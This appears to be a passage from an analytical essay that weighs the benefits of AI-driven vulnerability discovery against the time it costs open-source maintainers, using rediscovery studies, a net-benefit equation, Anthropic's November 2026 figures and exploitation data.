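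Later data weaken his claim that the supply of vulnerabilities hardly runs down. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Over seven and a half years, people reported significantly fewer flaws in the oldest code. The decline was slow, since the median flaw there survived for at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. These findings support Schneier's view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that a patch permanently stops attackers from using a flaw, at least on machines that receive it.

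A single value of p also leaves out large differences between flaws. Atefi and colleagues found that rediscoveries cluster in the first days after a report and then continue at a low rate for a long time. They infer that there are a limited number of easy-to-find flaws, which several people find at about the same time, and that other flaws may stay hidden for years.

### When attackers can run similar models

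AI lets attackers make more attempts to find a flaw. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who predicted that much serious vulnerability research would soon consist of pointing an AI agent at source code and asking it for flaws. Criminals can do the same. *AV/FW Adoption Sudies* (Rescorla, 2004), a mailing list post, quotes an opponent's calculation of how the number of attempts affects the chance of finding a flaw. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of finding a certain flaw, 100 attackers who try once each have a 39% chance that at least one of them finds it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

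The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one model are not. A model that misses a flaw because it misunderstands some part of the code may miss it a thousand times. The same correlation makes it more likely that defenders and attackers with similar models will find the same flaws. Two decades ago, Ozment named the use of similar tools as a cause of rediscovery. The kernel team's daily duplicates are therefore a good reason to think that p is now much higher for flaws that current models find easily.

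How much higher is unclear. The duplicates come from people who chose to report what they found, and attackers may search other code or lack access to the restricted models. Most of Aisle's January flaws in OpenSSL had no known second finder. Attackers may also prefer different flaws. In Chromium, 45% of externally reported flaws were of high severity, compared with 71% of those that attackers are known to have used. This comparison is rough because Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws used by attackers in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

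Frequent duplicates also reduce the credit that any single finder deserves. If someone else would have reported the image library's flaw a week later, the company's report brought the fix forward by only a week. According to Atefi and colleagues, the value of a report depends on the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. Widespread AI use makes both exploitation and independent reporting more likely, so fast repair becomes more important while each programme becomes easier to replace.

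### The terms of the account

The benefits and costs of a discovery programme can go into one equation:

net benefit = F × q × H − R × t × w − D

| Symbol | Meaning | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| F | Flaws fixed, each weighted by the share of users who have installed the fix | Counts of fixes; installation figures for a few products |
| q | Chance that attackers would have used such a flaw before someone else got it fixed | Only indirect evidence, from rediscovery and known attacks |
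| H | Average harm those attacks would have done | Almost none for open-source software |
| R | Reports that reached maintainers | Good for Anthropic, patchy for others |
| t | Maintainers' hours per report, including any repair | Estimates from a few people |
| w | Value of an hour, including the work it displaced | Wages are known; the displaced work is not |
| D | Harm from attacks that used the disclosed flaws against users without the fix | Patching delays and experiments, but no totals |

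The displaced work can reduce the benefit as well as add to the burden. If a team has time for five fixes a month and spends it all on an AI company's reports, fixes for other people's reports have to wait. The company can truthfully count five fixes, but users gain only to the extent that the flaws it reported were more serious than the ones left waiting.

D corresponds to Rescorla's public damage. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study, found that typically at most 14% of vulnerable machines had been patched when an exploit came out. Since then, updates have become faster in some products, but so has exploit writing. D should not count fully against a programme if someone else would have disclosed the same flaws soon afterwards.

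The equation covers one programme, such as Anthropic's scans of open-source code. A net assessment of AI's skill at finding flaws also has to subtract the harm from attacks in which criminals or spies used that skill. It needs a different baseline too, a world without the skill, where no other AI user would have reported the flaw a week later and no attacker would have found it with AI.

### The November figures in the account

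On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and 629 fixes. If each report took maintainers four hours on average, including any fix, they would have spent 20,348 hours in total, or about 32 hours per fix so far. Maintainers would have spent an average of about 30 hours per project, which is ten weeks' work for a volunteer with three free hours a week.

The result depends on several guesses. The next table varies them one at a time, using the range of 1.5 to 12 person-hours that Stenberg gave for curl.

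| Assumption | Hours spent | Fixes | Hours per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours for every report | 20,348 | 629 | 32 |
| 1.5 hours for every report | 7,631 | 629 | 12 |
| 12 hours for every report | 61,044 | 629 | 97 |
| 4 hours, but nobody has opened the 1,452 unanswered reports | 14,540 | 629 | 23 |
| 4 hours, plus the same for 1,654 duplicates that Anthropic no longer counts | 26,964 | 629 | 43 |
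| 4 hours, and maintainers eventually fix half of all reports | 20,348 | 2,544 | 8 |

Fixes still to come make a large difference to a net assessment. Maintainers have already read many of the reports they have not yet acted on, so their hours are counted before the resulting fixes are. In the first months of a programme, the burden per fix will therefore usually look higher than it turns out to be. But an evaluator can't assume that all the remaining fixes will arrive, because some open reports will turn out to be false, trivial or too low a priority for a busy team.

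At $72 an hour, the wage implied by Contrast Security's example, 32 hours cost about $2,300. If every user has installed the fix and D is zero, the programme breaks even when q × H reaches that amount. The average attack would therefore have to do $230,000 of damage across all users if the chance of attack were 1%, or $23,000 if it were 10%.

For a serious flaw in software that runs on millions of machines, either figure is low. For a crash in a rarely used option, the chance of attack may be so close to zero that no realistic harm would justify the time. Anthropic's reviewers give priority to serious findings in important projects, so the programme's benefits probably exceed its burden overall. But that judgement depends on q and H, which nobody has measured. The hours per fix in the table differ by a factor of about twelve, while reasonable guesses for q × H could differ by a factor of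 thousands. Better timekeeping by maintainers would therefore improve the estimate of the burden, but it would not show whether the total is positive.

A positive total would not make the burden acceptable either, because users and companies benefit from the avoided harm while maintainers spend the 32 hours and may get nothing in return.

### Which flaws attackers have used

The best recent evidence on attacks comes from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), which counts 1,061 CVEs discovered with AI tools. VulnCheck has evidence of real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. In the same half-year, it recorded the first known attacks on 495 CVEs of all kinds, equal to 1.4% of the new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

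AI-found flaws therefore seem about as attractive to attackers as others. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%, and the 1,061 may not be typical because few CVE records credit an AI system. Still, the rate should be far below average if AI found almost nothing but harmless flaws. The rate is better evidence against dismissing AI discoveries as trivial than any count of CVEs, though it leaves out flaws that never received a CVE.

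If attackers would use 1.3% of the 629 fixed flaws (about eight), nearly all of the security benefit would come from fixing those eight. Nobody can confidently identify them in advance, so there is reason to fix many flaws that will turn out not to matter. But a programme could fix hundreds more and add little protection if it missed the few that attackers would use.

Using 1.3% as q would be a mistake, because it reflects what attackers did after people had found, published and often fixed the flaws, whereas q concerns what they would have done without the programme. The figure may be too low because fixes prevented some attacks, others went unnoticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit recent flaws. The Decoder (2026) reports that half of the first known attacks came within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier.

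The rate may also be too high, because attackers learned of many flaws from their disclosure. According to The Decoder, attackers had used about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure. If the 14 AI-found flaws followed the same pattern, attackers used about three of them by that day and the other eleven only afterwards. Those eleven belong mainly in D, as harm that faster updates might have prevented. This fits Rescorla's expectation that most attacks follow disclosure, although victims are least likely to notice attacks on secret flaws.

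VulnCheck has a commercial interest here too, since its customers pay for help deciding which flaws can wait. Its earlier figure is similar. Bettini (2026) reports that 1% of 2025's vulnerabilities had confirmed attacks.

### Shortcuts and how they mislead

Because q and H are hard to estimate, people usually judge discovery programmes by something easier to count. In the invented example below, every common count favours programme A, but programme B does far more good. Both programmes' fixes have reached all users, and D is zero.

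| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10,000 | 500 |
| Reports sent | 1,000 | 60 |
| Findings that reviewers judged real | 950 | 54 |
| CVEs | 250 | 20 |
| Fixes | 300 | 40 |
| Chance of attack per fixed flaw | 0.1% | 3% |
| Harm avoided, at $500,000 per attack | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Maintainers' time, at 4 hours per report and $72 an hour | $288,000 | $17,000 |
| Net benefit | −$138,000 | +$583,000 |

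The number of **candidates** is the worst of these measures. A company can raise it by running its model for longer, and finding a candidate protects no one if nobody reports it. Garrity asked in June how many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog attackers would discover and use before the company got to them. A growing list of unreported candidates is concerning when attackers could find the same flaws.

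**CVEs** at least concern identified flaws, but their number depends on how each project assigns them, and practices differ widely between Firefox and the Linux kernel. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* explains that OpenSSL fixes most bugs through its ordinary process without a CVE. Critics can misuse the count as easily as promoters can. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) contrasts more than 23,000 Glasswing findings with 126 published CVEs. Most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, so the low CVE count mainly reflects the backlog of findings still to be reported.

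Reviewer-validated findings show how often a model is right about the code. They are useful for comparing models on the same task, but they don't account for maintainers' time. Programme A did more harm than good even though its reviewers accepted 95% of its reports.

The number of fixes is the closest measure of the benefit, but it gives curl's high-severity flaw from September the same weight as a harmless crash. A programme can also raise its count most easily by looking for flaws that are easy to fix. Weighting fixes by severity helps only if the ratings come from someone who knows how people use the software.

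### Fabricated reports from careless users

People disagree about whether an assessment of a model should count the hours maintainers lose to false reports that a chatbot made up and someone submitted without reading. Those against counting them argue that the sender made the decisive mistake. Findings from similar models drew praise at Mozilla and OpenSSL when people had checked them, so the tool did not make careless use inevitable. Holding model developers responsible for their least careful users might also lead them to withhold tools that careful users put to good use.

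The case for including fabricated chatbot reports is that a net assessment measures what changed, regardless of who is to blame. Without chatbots, hardly anyone could have produced a convincing crash log for a function that doesn't exist. Chatbot developers could foresee such use and can reduce it, for example by having a model run a reproducer before it reports a vulnerability.

Whether to count the hours maintainers lose to fabricated reports depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to release a model to the public should count them, whoever is at fault, but a company judging a programme that sends its own checked reports should leave out other people's slop. An assessment also shouldn't weigh the slop of 2025 against the discoveries of 2026 as if the same skill produced both, because much of the slop came from models that could write fluently about flaws but not find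 them. Models that can find flaws take up maintainers' time in a different way, by reporting real but trivial problems.

### Slow patching

Defenders of AI discovery can attribute a low fix rate to poor software maintenance rather than to the models. Slow patching predates language models: Rescorla complained about it in 2005, and kernel maintainers left most of syzbot's reports unfixed after 90 days. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed all 22 vulnerabilities from its first round with Claude, but the same model's findings could go unfixed for months in a project with one volunteer.

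However, the finder controls much of what slows maintainers down, including how many reports it sends at once, whether it attaches a tested patch, and whether it checks the findings first. Anthropic kept sending reports although maintainers had not fixed most of the earlier ones. A finder that knows a team can fix two flaws a month can't reasonably expect credit for the benefits of fixing twenty.

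A fix rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's skill, but a forecast of the model's benefits has to include it. If a project can fix five flaws a month and already receives eight good reports, a better model that sends sixteen will not increase the number of fixes. It can still help if it reports more serious flaws or supplies patches that save time. Otherwise it mostly gives maintainers more to read, while attackers with a similar model benefit immediately. Evaluators should ask how many more fixes a better model leads to, which may be very few even when it finds many more flaws.

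### Ordinary bugs

Counting ordinary bugs as a benefit can change the result more than any argument about accuracy. At four hours each, OSS Scanner's 45 findings in curl would have taken 180 hours to handle. That is 36 hours for each of the five vulnerabilities, but about 4.4 hours for each of the 41 real problems.

There are good reasons to count the other 36. Users are better off with a program that crashes less, whether or not an attacker could cause the crash. Some ordinary bugs may also be more dangerous than they look. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can combine several weak flaws into one working attack, though less capable groups cannot. Mozilla was glad to have the ordinary bugs in its batch.

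But Stenberg found curl's bugs too trivial to be worth the effort, and the maintainers could have spent that time preventing serious flaws. A company that promises better security should also not offer a long list of minor fixes as a substitute for finding vulnerabilities.

The fairest solution is to count ordinary bugs separately and let the maintainers decide what they are worth. A practical test is whether the team would have fixed the bug if it had been filed publicly without a security claim. If so, the fix has some value, though usually much less than fixing a serious vulnerability. If the team looked at the bug only because it had to answer a security report, the hours spent are a burden with little benefit to offset them.

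### Figures that would fill in the account

Developers hold some of the missing figures, and maintainers, software distributors and security companies hold the rest. An evaluator would need:

- for each month's reports, how many the maintainers judged to be vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, duplicates, not worth fixing or false, and how many still have no verdict, including reports that the finder later withdrew;
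- the hours maintainers spent on a random sample of reports, whatever the outcome, and the work they postponed;
- the maintainers' severity rating for each flaw they fixed;
- the dates of the report, the merged fix and the release, and the share of users with the fixed version 30 and 90 days later;
- how often someone else found the same flaw, and when;
- which of the flaws attackers used, whether they began before or after disclosure, and how much damage they did;
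- for a judgement on AI's skill as a whole, the known attacks in which someone used AI to find the flaw.

Most of these require only better records. The chance that attackers would have found a flaw is harder to estimate, but Anthropic is unusually well placed to try. RAND needed rare access to a secret collection for its study, and Anthropic has unintentionally built up a similar one. Each month, it could check how many of the roughly 4,100 reviewed but unreported findings, excluding known duplicates, had turned up in someone else's report, in a fix or in an attack. It would not have to delay any reports, because the backlog already exists.

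Projects had patched 18 of the findings before Anthropic reported them, which gives a first hint of how often others find the same flaws. If all 18 were among the 202 findings that the ledger listed as fixed in August, they made up about 9% of that group. The share may be lower among all findings, because Anthropic can publish a finding sooner if a patch already exists. It also covers only flaws that other defenders found. To learn how often attackers find the same flaws, Anthropic would have to compare its unreported findings with the flaws used in real attacks, which companies such as VulnCheck already track.
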